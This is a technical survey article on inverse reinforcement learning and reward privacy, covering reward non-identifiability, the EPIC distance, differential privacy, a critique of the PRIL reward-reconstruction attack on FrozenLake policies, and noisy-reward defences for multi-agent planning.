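# Privacy, security and reliability problems of inverse reinforcement learning

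## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what can leak or go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that uses an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent appears to be trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a numerical score for each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers a reward. The economic theory of revealed preference similarly infers what people want from what they choose.

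Engineers use IRL when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to specify. Considerate driving, for example, is hard to write as a formula, but a computer can record many people doing it. Researchers have also applied IRL to robots, animal behaviour and the fine-tuning of language models. A company or a military unit may have good reasons to keep its goals secret, but IRL could reveal them from behaviour that others can observe. Anyone who relies on a reward inferred by IRL is also trusting the people who supplied the behaviour and the assumptions behind the inference.

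### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The process is Markov because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every earlier step, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

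A policy's occupancy measure is how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of reward times occupancy. For a given policy and environment, the occupancy measure does not depend on the reward. Someone who watches the agent for long enough can estimate the occupancy measure, and IRL tries to infer the reward from it.

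### The inverse problem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem roughly as follows. An observer sees a policy computed from an unknown reward and must return a reward as similar as possible to the unknown one. The unknown reward is called the true reward, the observer's answer is the recovered reward, and the observed agent is the demonstrator. In practice, the observer usually sees a finite set of recorded runs instead of the policy itself.

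Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, an assumed rule that links the two. The simplest rule is that the demonstrator acts optimally. Since people make mistakes, many methods instead assume noisy choice, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still happen. The best-known method of this kind is maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and co-workers developed between 2008 and 2013.

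1. Choose features, meaning measurable properties of a step such as distance covered or closeness to another car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
2. Compute the demonstrator's average total of each feature, with discounting.
3. Among all policies that produce the same averages, take the one whose action choices are the most random, that is, the one with the highest causal entropy.
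4. Find the weights that make this policy the best noisy response. An algorithm can start from a guess, compute the noisy policy for it, raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than the policy does, lower the others, and repeat until the averages agree.

Step 3 prefers randomness because many policies match the averages, and choosing one that is more predictable than necessary would add an assumption that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the argument in game-theoretic terms. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those that fit the data, the maximum entropy choice minimizes the expected prediction loss (log loss).

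"Causal" means that the entropy covers only the agent's own choices, each conditional on what the agent has seen so far. Ziebart's 2008 version measured the entropy of whole runs, which included randomness from the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that a policy could then score well just by seeking states where outcomes are highly random. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that the two versions are identical when the environment has no randomness. The method is still in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

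The resulting policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the value of the action (future reward plus a bonus for staying random) and α sets the amount of noise. If going forward is worth 1 more than waiting, the agent goes forward 73% of the time at α = 1 and more than 99% of the time at α = 0.2. Skalse and Abate defend the model with the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route whose connections could fail, since someone who knows that they make mistakes will avoid plans where a mistake has bad consequences.

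### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even perfect data and a correct behavioural model do not uniquely determine the reward. A corridor with positions A, B and G, in that order, illustrates this. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that starts at A walks to B and then to G, for a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

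Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. With Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(G) = 0, the step from A to B gains 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. The step from B to G gains 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, so its reward is now −4. The new reward is positive for reaching the middle of the corridor and negative for reaching the goal, but the return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9.

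The agent also cannot collect the 4.5 repeatedly by walking back and forth. Going back from B to A gives a reward of −5, which is −4.5 after one step of discounting and cancels the gain. Waiting at B forever returns 0 under the original reward and −5 under the shaped one, while entering G from B returns 1 and −4. Shaping lowers the return of every option from B by 5, so their ranking does not change. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula: over a run of T steps, shaping adds γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state) to the return. On an endless run the first term goes to zero, and the second is fixed before the agent acts. A noisy demonstrator reveals no more about Φ than a perfect one does, because shaping changes the return of every action available in a state by the same amount.

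Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showing that any kind of addition other than shaping completely changes the optimal policies for some combination of reward and environment.

Other ambiguities are more serious. Suppose an agent can reach any of three places and always goes to its favourite. The observer cannot tell which of the other two the agent prefers, because a reward that swaps them fits the behaviour just as well. All the rewards that fit the behaviour form the feasible set, which depends on the assumed behavioural model. Maximum entropy IRL picks one reward from this set, while Bayesian IRL returns a probability distribution over rewards.

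### Comparing two rewards

All this makes it hard to say how close a recovered reward is to the true one. Subtracting the two, number by number, can give a large difference even when they rank every policy the same way. In the corridor, two such rewards differ by 4.5 and −5, although the original reward is only 1. Subtraction can also give a small difference for rewards that lead to opposite behaviour, such as 0.01 and −0.01 for entering G, which differ by only 0.02. Skalse and Abate object on these grounds to earlier work on the robustness of IRL, which measured error by Euclidean distance.

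Gleave and colleagues proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to get around this. EPIC first converts each reward into a canonical form that contains no trace of shaping. The corridor's reward depends only on the two states, so the actions can drop out of the formula, and the canonical reward for a step from s to s′ is

R(s, s′) + γ·E[R(s′, X)] − E[R(s, X)] − γ·E[R(Y, X)]

where E is an average and X and Y are states drawn independently at random. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, s′), but it lowers E[R(s, X)] by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. Φ(s′) cancels in the same way against the second term, and the last term takes out what is left, including any constant shift. To apply this to the corridor one has to say what impossible jumps would pay. Let any entry into G from elsewhere pay 1 and everything else 0, with the potential terms added for the shaped version,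 and draw the states uniformly:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 | −0.233 |
| B to G | 1 | −4 | 0.467 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of transitions and calculates the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, while a reward and its negative have a distance of 1.

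EPIC distances depend heavily on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They included a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near an out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With transitions sampled from random wandering, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, less than the 0.036 for a reward learned by regression on correct labels. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, while those trained on the regression reward scored −5.47, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 only when the sample mixed random and expert movement.

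Wulfe and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that, while a hand-written reward has a value for those impossible jumps, a neural network that has never seen one will return something arbitrary. Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where K grows as the sample covers the relevant transitions more thinly and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward. This bound is nearly uninformative when a reward is large but makes little difference between one policy and another. *STARC* (2023), a later paper on reward distances, proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning roughly that a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC is still far better than subtraction, but when the EPIC distance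 is small, it is worth checking where the transitions came from.

### Secrecy, membership and correctness

People who write about "the privacy and security of IRL" may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one can be useless for the others.

Secrecy fails if an observer can learn the owner's reward from behaviour. The owner might be a company with a trading strategy or a person with a daily routine. Non-uniqueness protects the owner very little. An observer who recovers the shaped corridor reward has different numbers from the true reward, but can still compute the optimal policy and see that the agent is heading for G. An auditor who measured leakage by subtracting one reward from the other would find a large error and wrongly conclude that the secret was safe.

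Some IRL researchers raise this danger themselves. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) present a method that infers a distribution of rewards for each action. Their impact statement mentions military uses and warns that surveillance could use IRL "to infer personal goals without consent". They do not measure how well this would work on people, but one of their experiments gives some idea of what behaviour can reveal. They inferred a reward from 159 recorded sequences of mice exploring an arena with no explicit reward, using only the animals' movements, coded as ten types. The average of the inferred reward had a correlation of around 0.3 with the animals' dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward signals, which the method was not given. That correlation explains only about 9% of the variance.

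Publishing a learned reward can compromise the privacy of the people who supplied the data. If a hospital learns a reward from the decisions of two hundred doctors and publishes it, an outsider may be able to tell whether a particular doctor's decisions were in the training set. This attack, called membership inference, can succeed even if the reward is badly wrong, because an outsider can detect an unusual record that the model has memorised, however inaccurate the model is otherwise.

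Anyone who uses a recovered reward needs it to be correct, but how correct depends on the use. Skalse and Abate note that a reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it produces good copies of the behavior, while one used to find out what someone wants must match them. In the maze experiments, Gleave and colleagues ran adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a companion policy together. With a reward that depended only on the state, the companion policy earned −5.43, close to expert level. A new policy trained from scratch on the same recovered reward, in the same maze, earned −27.3. The reward seems to have been reasonable along the paths that the companion took and poor everywhere else.

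Secrecy and correctness conflict because more accurate inference reveals more of what an owner may want to hide. The literature does not always distinguish between them. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) organize their survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning by the parts of the Markov decision process. Under "privacy of reward function", they list an adversarial IRL algorithm designed to recover rewards that remain valid when the environment changes. The algorithm addresses correctness and does not protect privacy.

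The survey nonetheless shows where the subject stood in 2023. It observes that researchers mostly used IRL to obtain rewards for learning systems and seldom studied its own security or privacy, although inferring a reward "naturally prompts thoughts of privacy leakage and unreliable models". It also lists the problem as a direction for future work, because IRL can be used to attack someone else's reward and because its own training data may leak. Its comparison of attack types marks membership inference as a threat to deep learning and to federated learning (where many parties train one model without pooling their data), but not to reinforcement learning, so the membership question had hardly come up in this field.

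### What differential privacy protects

The standard tool for the membership question is differential privacy. Take two datasets D and D′ that are adjacent, meaning that they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε gives stricter privacy. At ε = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most 1.105 times as likely. The most common way to achieve this for a numerical answer is to add noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the largest change one record could cause in the answer, divided by ε.

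The guarantee in this definition covers exactly one "record", the unit by which adjacent datasets differ. A record might be a single action, a full run, or everything that one person contributed. A policy that is private with respect to single actions may still reveal a lot about a person who contributed ten thousand of them.

The post-processing rule is that no computation on a private output can weaken the privacy guarantee unless it goes back to the data. To prove this, let g be any fixed computation. Then g(M(D)) is in O exactly when M(D) is in the set of outputs that g sends to O, and the inequality already holds for that set. The rule also covers computations with their own randomness, since each is a random choice among fixed ones. Data owners like this rule because they can publish a private output without worrying about what analysts will do with it later.

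That promise covers less than it may seem to. Suppose 1,000 drivers each choose between a quick toll road and a slow free road, and 800 take the free one. The operator publishes the count with privacy budget ε = 0.1. Replacing one driver's record changes the count by at most 1, so the noise has scale 10 and a standard deviation of about 14. This protects each driver well, since even an outsider who knew the other 999 choices, and was undecided about the last driver, would end up at most 52.5% sure of that driver's choice.

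The outsider can now run IRL on the published number. Under noisy choice with α = 1, a share of 80% means that the free road is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than the toll road. If the noise moves the count by one standard deviation, the estimate shifts to about 1.30 or 1.48, so the outsider still learns fairly precisely how this group trades time against money. This doesn't violate the privacy guarantee, because the calculation only post-processes the published number. The preference is a pattern shared across the drivers' records, and noise large enough to hide one record is far too small to hide all of them. The guarantee covers k records at once only with a budget of kε. For all 1,000 drivers that budget is 100, which gives a bound of exp(100), too large to provide any meaningful protection.

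Hiding a robot's goal is like hiding information about the whole group of drivers rather than about one driver. The robot's reward shapes every step it takes, so a privacy guarantee for one step or one run doesn't hide the reward from someone who examines the whole policy. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which an observer ran IRL on policies trained with differential privacy, and the error in the reconstructed reward did not depend on the privacy parameter ε.

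## Reconstructing the reward behind a differentially private policy

Lei and colleagues cite an attack from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether private training hides a reward from IRL. The paper calls the procedure a reward reconstruction attack and the framework around it PRIL, for Privacy-Aware Inverse RL. A shorter version by Prakash and colleagues appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022.

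In PRIL, an owner trains a policy with a differentially private algorithm and deploys it. The attacker knows the environment, including its transition probabilities, and the whole policy, even for states the agent seldom visits. PRIL runs IRL on this policy and on one trained by the same algorithm without noise, and measures how far each recovered reward is from the true one. If the noise protects the reward, the private policy should give the larger distance. Prakash and colleagues have in mind cases such as a shop that trains a separate recommendation policy for each customer, with the customer's ratings as the reward. Private training would be of little use if someone could recover the ratings from the policy.

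### Turning a policy into a reward

The attack uses one of the oldest IRL methods, from *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). The method assumes that the policy π is optimal and computes one reward value R(s) per state.

1. Write the value of each state under the policy as V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where P_π is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows π. V is linear in the unknown R.
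2. For every state s and every action a that the policy rejects there, compute the margin m(s, a). This is the expected V of the next state after the policy's action, minus the expected V of the next state after a.
3. Require every margin to be at least zero, which makes the policy optimal, and every |R(s)| to be at most a limit R_max.
4. Among the rewards that remain, maximise Σ_s min_a m(s, a) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|.

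A reward of zero everywhere passes step 3 because it makes every policy optimal. The first term in step 4 therefore favours rewards under which the policy outperforms the next-best alternative by a wide margin. The second term penalises the reward's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that this penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states. The whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

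The recovered reward depends heavily on λ, even when the policy is the same. In a version of the earlier corridor A, B, G that runs forever, the agent receives a reward R(s) for each step spent in s, with γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1. It always goes right, and at G it stays put. The objective is 3.8R(G) − 2R(A) − 1.8R(B), minus the penalty. With λ = 1, the program returns 1 for G and −1 for both A and B. With λ = 3, it returns 1 for G and 0 elsewhere, and with λ = 4 it returns 0 everywhere.

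### Where the noise goes

In PRIL, the secret to be protected is the reward function. Prakash and colleagues treat two reward functions as adjacent if the L2 norm of their difference (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most 1. They use (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a looser version of the definition that adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, and they set δ to 10⁻⁵. They also assume the entire training process is public, including every gradient, although their attacker uses only the finished policy.

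Value iteration, the simplest of the three learning algorithms, repeats the Bellman update

V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

until the values settle. The private version adds Gaussian noise to the result of each update. An owner who planned to publish only the final values could add noise once, at the end.

The other two algorithms train neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future rewards. In both algorithms, the noise is added to the gradients, the directions in which training moves the network's weights. The private optimiser splits a batch of 50 steps into five groups of ten, shortens any group's gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds Gaussian noise before changing the weights. Prakash and colleagues tested both algorithms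 with three variants, which differ in the optimiser and the network's activation function. In PPO, they added noise only to the actor's gradients, because this had performed better in earlier work than adding it to the critic's or to both.

The last method, functional noise, adds a random function to the DQN's value estimates during training. The eight classes of private policy are value iteration, three noisy-gradient versions of DQN, three of PPO, and DQN with functional noise.

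### Twenty-four frozen lakes

FrozenLake is a standard test environment in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal and does not always move in the direction it chooses. Prakash and colleagues made 24 maps, half of them 5×5 and half 10×10, with some cells that give extra reward and holes that send the agent back to the start with a low reward. They trained all eight classes on each map at nine privacy budgets (0.1, 0.105, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and no privacy) and repeated each experiment ten times. The 17,280 runs took three weeks on eight GPUs and eight CPUs.

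They measured the error of each recovered reward in four ways. Three are the L1, L2 and L∞ distances between the original and recovered rewards, each computed after scaling both rewards to length 1 in the same norm. The L∞ distance is the largest difference in any one state. The fourth measure is the number of states where the reward changes sign.

None of the four distances showed a trend with ε for any class of policy, on either grid size. The private policies gave distances quite similar to those of policies trained without noise. Prakash and colleagues conclude that privacy in the policy "does not translate to privacy in reward". DQN policies protected the reward best, followed by PPO and then value iteration, although the three earned similar returns. Functional noise produced perfectly straight lines across all budgets and much lower returns. Prakash and colleagues report checking the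 implementation for errors.

They also show heatmaps of four rewards recovered from value iteration. One clearly shows an obstacle on the right of the map. In another, the attack identifies the rewarding blocks of a 10×10 maze. It also marks a dead-end corner as valuable on one map, and gets the centre wrong on a map where the agent keeps to the edges.

The ranking of the three algorithms probably has little to do with privacy noise, since the distances were similar without it. It more likely arises because the linear program treats the action in every state as optimal. A neural network can choose badly in states it rarely reaches and still earn a good return, but the program uses those mistakes as evidence about the reward. Value iteration makes fewer such mistakes because it computes a value for every state. An attacker who gave less weight to rarely visited states might well remove the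 DQN's advantage.

### Does the attack recover much at any budget?

A flat line can mean that the noise fails to protect the reward, or that the attack does badly with or without noise. A random-guess baseline would help tell these apart, but the experiment's only baseline is the same attack on a policy trained without noise.

A fair baseline would be an attacker who ignores the policy but knows the transition probabilities. In FrozenLake, a run ends at the goal and restarts after a hole, so this attacker could guess a high reward at the goal and a low one at each hole without using IRL. Some of the structure in the heatmaps could therefore come from the transition probabilities rather than the policy.

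The experiment contains a rough substitute for a random guess. For DQN and PPO at ε = 0.1, Prakash and colleagues list noise with a standard deviation of 94,229, while each group's gradient has a length of at most 1. (At ε = 0.105 the standard deviation is only 150.) Even if all five groups' gradients pointed the same way at every update, the signal would need more than 300 million updates to match the noise. A policy trained this way can hardly depend on the reward. If the attack does about as well on it as on a noise-free policy, by these distances it recovers almost nothing from DQN or PPO at any budget. Prakash and colleagues don't make this comparison. The value iteration heatmaps are better evidence of a leak, but they cover only four of the 24 maps.

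The distances also count harmless shaping as error. In the corridor, the reward (−1, −1, 1) that the program returns at λ = 1 is (0, 0, 1) doubled, minus 1 in every state. On an endless run this ranks all policies identically, because subtracting a constant is a case of potential shaping. Yet the L1 distance between the two after scaling is 1.33 out of a maximum of 2, whereas EPIC would give 0. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, switched to EPIC, correlation and the performance of policies trained on the recovered reward. Paruchuri had worked on the original attack. The three also object that differential privacy relies on the wrong notion of closeness between rewards, which concerns defences that add noise to the reward.

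The software may have a more basic fault. Prakash and colleagues say they used a reference implementation by Matthew Alger, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Alger, 2017) provides a function for the linear program. Step 1 requires P_π, the transitions when the agent follows the policy in every state. That function instead uses the transitions for a single action, the one the policy takes in the state being examined, as if the agent would repeat that action forever.

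In a 2×2 grid, for example, suppose the agent starts at the bottom left and the goal at the top right gives a reward of 1 per step. The policy goes right and then up, which is optimal. To evaluate "right" at the start, the code assumes that the agent keeps going right, so it stays in the bottom-right corner and earns nothing. Going up first and then right forever reaches the goal, for a return of 99 at γ = 0.99. The margin is therefore −99, and the program rejects the true reward. If Prakash and colleagues ran this function unchanged, the attack was inaccurate even without noise, and its errors would have hidden much of any effect the noise had.

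The ten repetitions don't help much either. Prakash and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0 and report that the recovered reward for each state varied between runs by only about 10⁻¹⁹. One of their examples is value iteration at ε = 0.5, where the listed noise is 83.2. Independent draws of that size should change some of the agent's choices, so the runs probably reused the same random numbers.

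### Does the privacy guarantee hold?

Here the protected input is the reward function itself, so the explanation from the earlier example of the 1,000 drivers doesn't apply. In that example, a valid guarantee for individual records can still leave a group's preference exposed.

Suppose that a goal worth 1 is in one of two corners and the attacker thinks both equally likely. The two possible rewards differ by 1.41 in L2 norm, but a reward with 0.5 in each corner is adjacent to both, so the guarantee applies across two steps with a total budget of 2ε. At ε = 0.1, ignoring the tiny δ, no attack could make the attacker more than 55% sure of the right corner. If IRL really locates such a goal at ε = 0.1, the policy did not have the privacy that its ε implies. This conclusion would be weaker for rewards much larger than 1, because the guarantee weakens as rewards get further apart.

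Prakash and colleagues base the noise for value iteration on a proof in their appendix. They claim that the value functions of two adjacent rewards differ by at most |S|/(|S| − 1) in L2 norm, where |S| is the number of states. For 25 states the bound is 1.04, which they round up to 1.05.

A counterexample that is not in the paper shows that the claim is false. It has 25 states, no termination and γ = 0.99, and its two rewards differ by 0.2 in every state. The L2 norm of the difference is √(25 × 0.04) = 1, so the rewards are adjacent. But each state's value differs by 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, so the L2 distance between the value functions is 100. Termination makes the gap smaller, but the bound still fails, since with runs of ten steps the value of the starting state alone differs by 1.9.

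The proof goes wrong when it solves an inequality of the form x ≤ d + |S|x for x. This requires dividing by 1 − |S|, which is negative, so the inequality reverses and gives a lower bound on x instead of the upper bound the proof needs.

A single Bellman update is much less sensitive. If both calculations start from the same previous values, the new value of each state differs by no more than the reward in that state does. The L2 distance is then at most 1, so the figure of 1.05 is large enough for one update. But value iteration runs many updates, and each one uses the secret reward again. For a fixed privacy budget, the standard deviation of the noise must grow with the square root of the number of updates.

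The noise that Prakash and colleagues list for value iteration doesn't grow in this way. At ε = 1 they give a standard deviation of 20.80. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the textbook formula for one release of a quantity with sensitivity 1.05 gives 20.80 as the variance, which makes the standard deviation 4.56. If they did use 20.80 as the standard deviation, the noise is enough for about 21 updates. But the algorithm should run to its limit of 10,000 updates, because fresh noise would keep the values from settling to within the required 10⁻¹⁰. That many updates would require a standard deviation of about 456.

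The neural networks have a different problem because their listed ε applies to single training examples and not to the reward function. Private optimisers normally scale their noise to hide one example, which affects the gradient of one group, but changing the reward function can change the gradients of all five groups in every batch. PPO's critic also trains on the rewards without noise, so the rewards are not protected if the entire training process is public.

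All this weakens the study's main conclusion. The policies probably never had a valid guarantee for the reward function, so the study doesn't show that IRL can defeat one. It still supports a narrower practical warning that an owner should check what a small ε on a training algorithm covers before taking it as evidence that the reward is hidden.

### Inferring the environment instead

Two years earlier, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) had run the opposite attack in *How You Act Tells a Lot*. Their attacker knows the reward and tries to learn the environment in which the policy trained, such as the floor plan of a private building. The researchers had noticed that an agent trained to avoid obstacles on one map had memorised the map and kept taking the same detour after they removed the obstacles.

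The main experiment used navigation agents trained on 20 floor plans of 7×7 cells. The agents sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions. The attacker could query the policy but not inspect its weights, and knew the goal's position and some rules of architecture, for example that walls are one cell thick. The attacker used a genetic algorithm to search for the floor plan. The algorithm generated candidate maps, computed the best policy for each, and scored each map by how often its policy agreed with the target policy. It kept the best maps, then combined and mutated them to produce the next generation.

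| Search method | Cells correct, DQN agent | Cells correct, policy-gradient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps, keeping the best match | 61.31% | 68.55% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.63% | 71.42% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.55% | 95.83% |

The first row, random search, provides the kind of comparison that PRIL lacks, although random search also uses the policy to choose among its guesses. Without this comparison, 89.55% would look more impressive than it is. Pan and colleagues attribute the better result on policy-gradient agents to the fact that they reveal a probability for every action, while a DQN reveals only its top choice. The linear program in Alger's code accepts only one action per state, so using it to attack PPO would discard this extra information.

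In a second experiment, the attacker had to identify which of several candidate environments a policy was trained in. Pan and colleagues trained their own "shadow" policies in each candidate, recorded how well these performed in all the others, and fitted a classifier to the results. The classifier picked the correct configuration of a simulated hopping robot from six options 81.3% of the time, and the correct road surface in a driving simulator from five options 94.3% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 17% and 20% of the time. Pan and colleagues suggest that policies which generalise to new environments should leak less, but they did not test this as a defence.

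### Attacks and guarantees since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the FrozenLake experiment with a random baseline and a reward distance that ignores shaping. Chirra and colleagues cite its main finding, then turn to deception as an alternative. They add that functional noise makes the agent's performance erratic. In a four-room maze, its expected reward varied widely across five random seeds as the noise increased.

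Stronger attacks on rewards should be possible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show how to resolve the ambiguity of a noisy demonstrator's reward. The observer needs to see behavior under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. An owner who reuses one secret reward in several settings therefore reveals more than PRIL's single policy does. *IR³* (2026) applies reward reconstruction to language models and checks the results against known reward models.

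Other recent attacks target training data and use gradients, which PRIL's attacker does not use. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reconstructs training data from the gradients that participants share, and its results depend on the noise. Noise with a variance of 10⁻⁴ or less barely affected the policy but failed to stop the attack, while noise with a variance above 10⁻² stopped the attack but severely damaged the policy. Noise that reaches the information under attack should have this effect, which makes PRIL's flat lines look more like a measurement fault.

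*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by using the order of the gradients. Its attack recovers an agent's actions almost perfectly, along with a rough version of its observations, in under 5 milliseconds per frame. Pruning the gradients or mildly reducing their precision left substantial leakage. Anyone who assumes that every gradient may be public therefore needs a privacy guarantee that covers all of them.

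Private training has also proved harder than the 2021 experiments suggested. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) write in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* that no earlier work had convincingly achieved deep reinforcement learning with differential privacy guarantees, even on fairly small problems. Their algorithm does provide such guarantees, but for single trajectories and not for the reward.

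*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) treats reward functions as private data. Each user contributes one episode and a personal reward function, which may reveal interests or beliefs, and the algorithm averages rewards across users to reduce the noise it has to add. This can hide one person's reward among many. A company with a single secret reward has no others to average it with, so the noise has to obscure the goal the policy is supposed to pursue.

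## Adding noise to the reward before planning

The noisy value iteration that Prakash and colleagues tested used the secret reward in every update, so the noise had to grow with the number of updates. An owner who knows the reward can avoid this by adding noise to it once and planning with the noisy version. *Differentially Private Reward Functions for Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) develops this method for teams of agents that outsiders can watch, such as vehicles in traffic. The paper cites IRL as a way for an observer to learn what the team intends.

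*Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2020) had used the same approach to protect transition probabilities, which might represent a company's knowledge of how a market behaves. It uses a special kind of noise because probabilities can't be negative and must sum to 1. Ordinary Gaussian noise works for rewards because they can be any numbers.

### From a noisy reward to a private policy

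Benvenuti and colleagues treat a reward function as a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Two tables are adjacent if they differ in exactly one entry, by at most b. With b = 1, changing one entry from 5 to 6 gives an adjacent table, but moving a goal worth 5 to another cell does not, because that changes two entries by more than 1 each.

The method adds independent Gaussian noise to every entry, with standard deviation

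σ = b(q + √(q² + 2ε)) / (2ε)

where q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For b = 1 and δ = 0.01, σ is 2.52 at ε = 1 and 23.5 at ε = 0.1.

A planner then computes the best policy for the noisy table. Because it doesn't use the true table, planning is post-processing and the policy inherits the (ε, δ) guarantee. The guarantee also applies to anything an observer infers by running IRL on the policy or on recordings of the agents. The proof is much simpler than the one in the FrozenLake study because it doesn't involve working out how a change in reward spreads through value iteration. The noise also covers changes spread over many entries, as long as their combined L2 norm is at most b. Prakash and colleagues were trying to provide this kind of protection.

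The privacy guarantee no longer holds if the owner goes back to the true reward. Benvenuti and colleagues measure the "cost of privacy", a term from Gohari and colleagues, as the difference in true return between the private policy and the optimal one. An owner who redraws the noise until this cost looks acceptable is using the true reward to choose the policy, which the proof doesn't cover. Drawing fresh noise for each new policy also uses up more of the privacy budget, so reusing one noisy table is safer.

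### Noise on each agent's reward or on the team's

In a team of N agents, the joint reward is the average of the agents' own rewards. An aggregator collects the agents' reward tables, computes a joint policy and sends each agent its part. With input perturbation, each agent adds noise to its own reward table before sending it. With output perturbation, the agents send their true reward tables and the aggregator adds noise to the joint reward table.

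Benvenuti and colleagues find that adding noise to each agent's reward table works better than adding it centrally to the joint table. Central noise usually works better, because one draw on a total distorts it less than a separate draw for every contributor, but here the joint table is much larger than the individual ones. An agent's reward depends on where everyone is and on its own action, so each entry in its table reappears in the joint table for every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and four actions each, one entry has 4⁹ = 262,144 copies, and under output perturbation the noise must be large enough to mask a change in all of them.

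The first two noise columns below show the published standard deviations at ε = 1, which are consistent with b = 1, δ = 0.01 and four actions per agent. The last two columns are additional calculations using the same settings.

| Agents | Input noise, each agent's table | Output noise, published | Output noise, exact sensitivity | Input noise left in the joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.524 | 2.524 | 2.52 | 2.52 |
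| 2 | 2.524 | 5.049 | 2.52 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 2.524 | 129.3 | 8.08 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 2.524 | 66,174 | 129 | 0.80 |

The published comparison greatly exaggerates the gap. Gaussian noise needs to scale with the L2 norm of the change, which is 51.2 when 262,144 copies each change by 0.1. The proof uses the L1 norm instead, which is 26,214. Input perturbation is still better after this correction, because averaging the agents' tables cancels some of their noise. Even a trusted aggregator would do better to add the noise to the individual tables.

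Input perturbation has other advantages. The agents don't have to trust the aggregator, and each can choose its own ε. The guarantee covers a change to one entry in every agent's table at once, while output perturbation covers a change to only one entry across the whole team.

### What the noise costs

Benvenuti and colleagues tested both designs in a 4×4 grid where two agents should meet in one corner. Each agent gets a reward of 5 for staying there while the other is also there, and −1 otherwise. At ε = 1.3, input perturbation reduced the return by 5% on average. Planning took 0.016% more computation, less than a third of one extra pass through the joint reward table. Output perturbation needed ε = 6 to perform as well as input perturbation did at ε = 1, although some of that difference comes from the loose bound.

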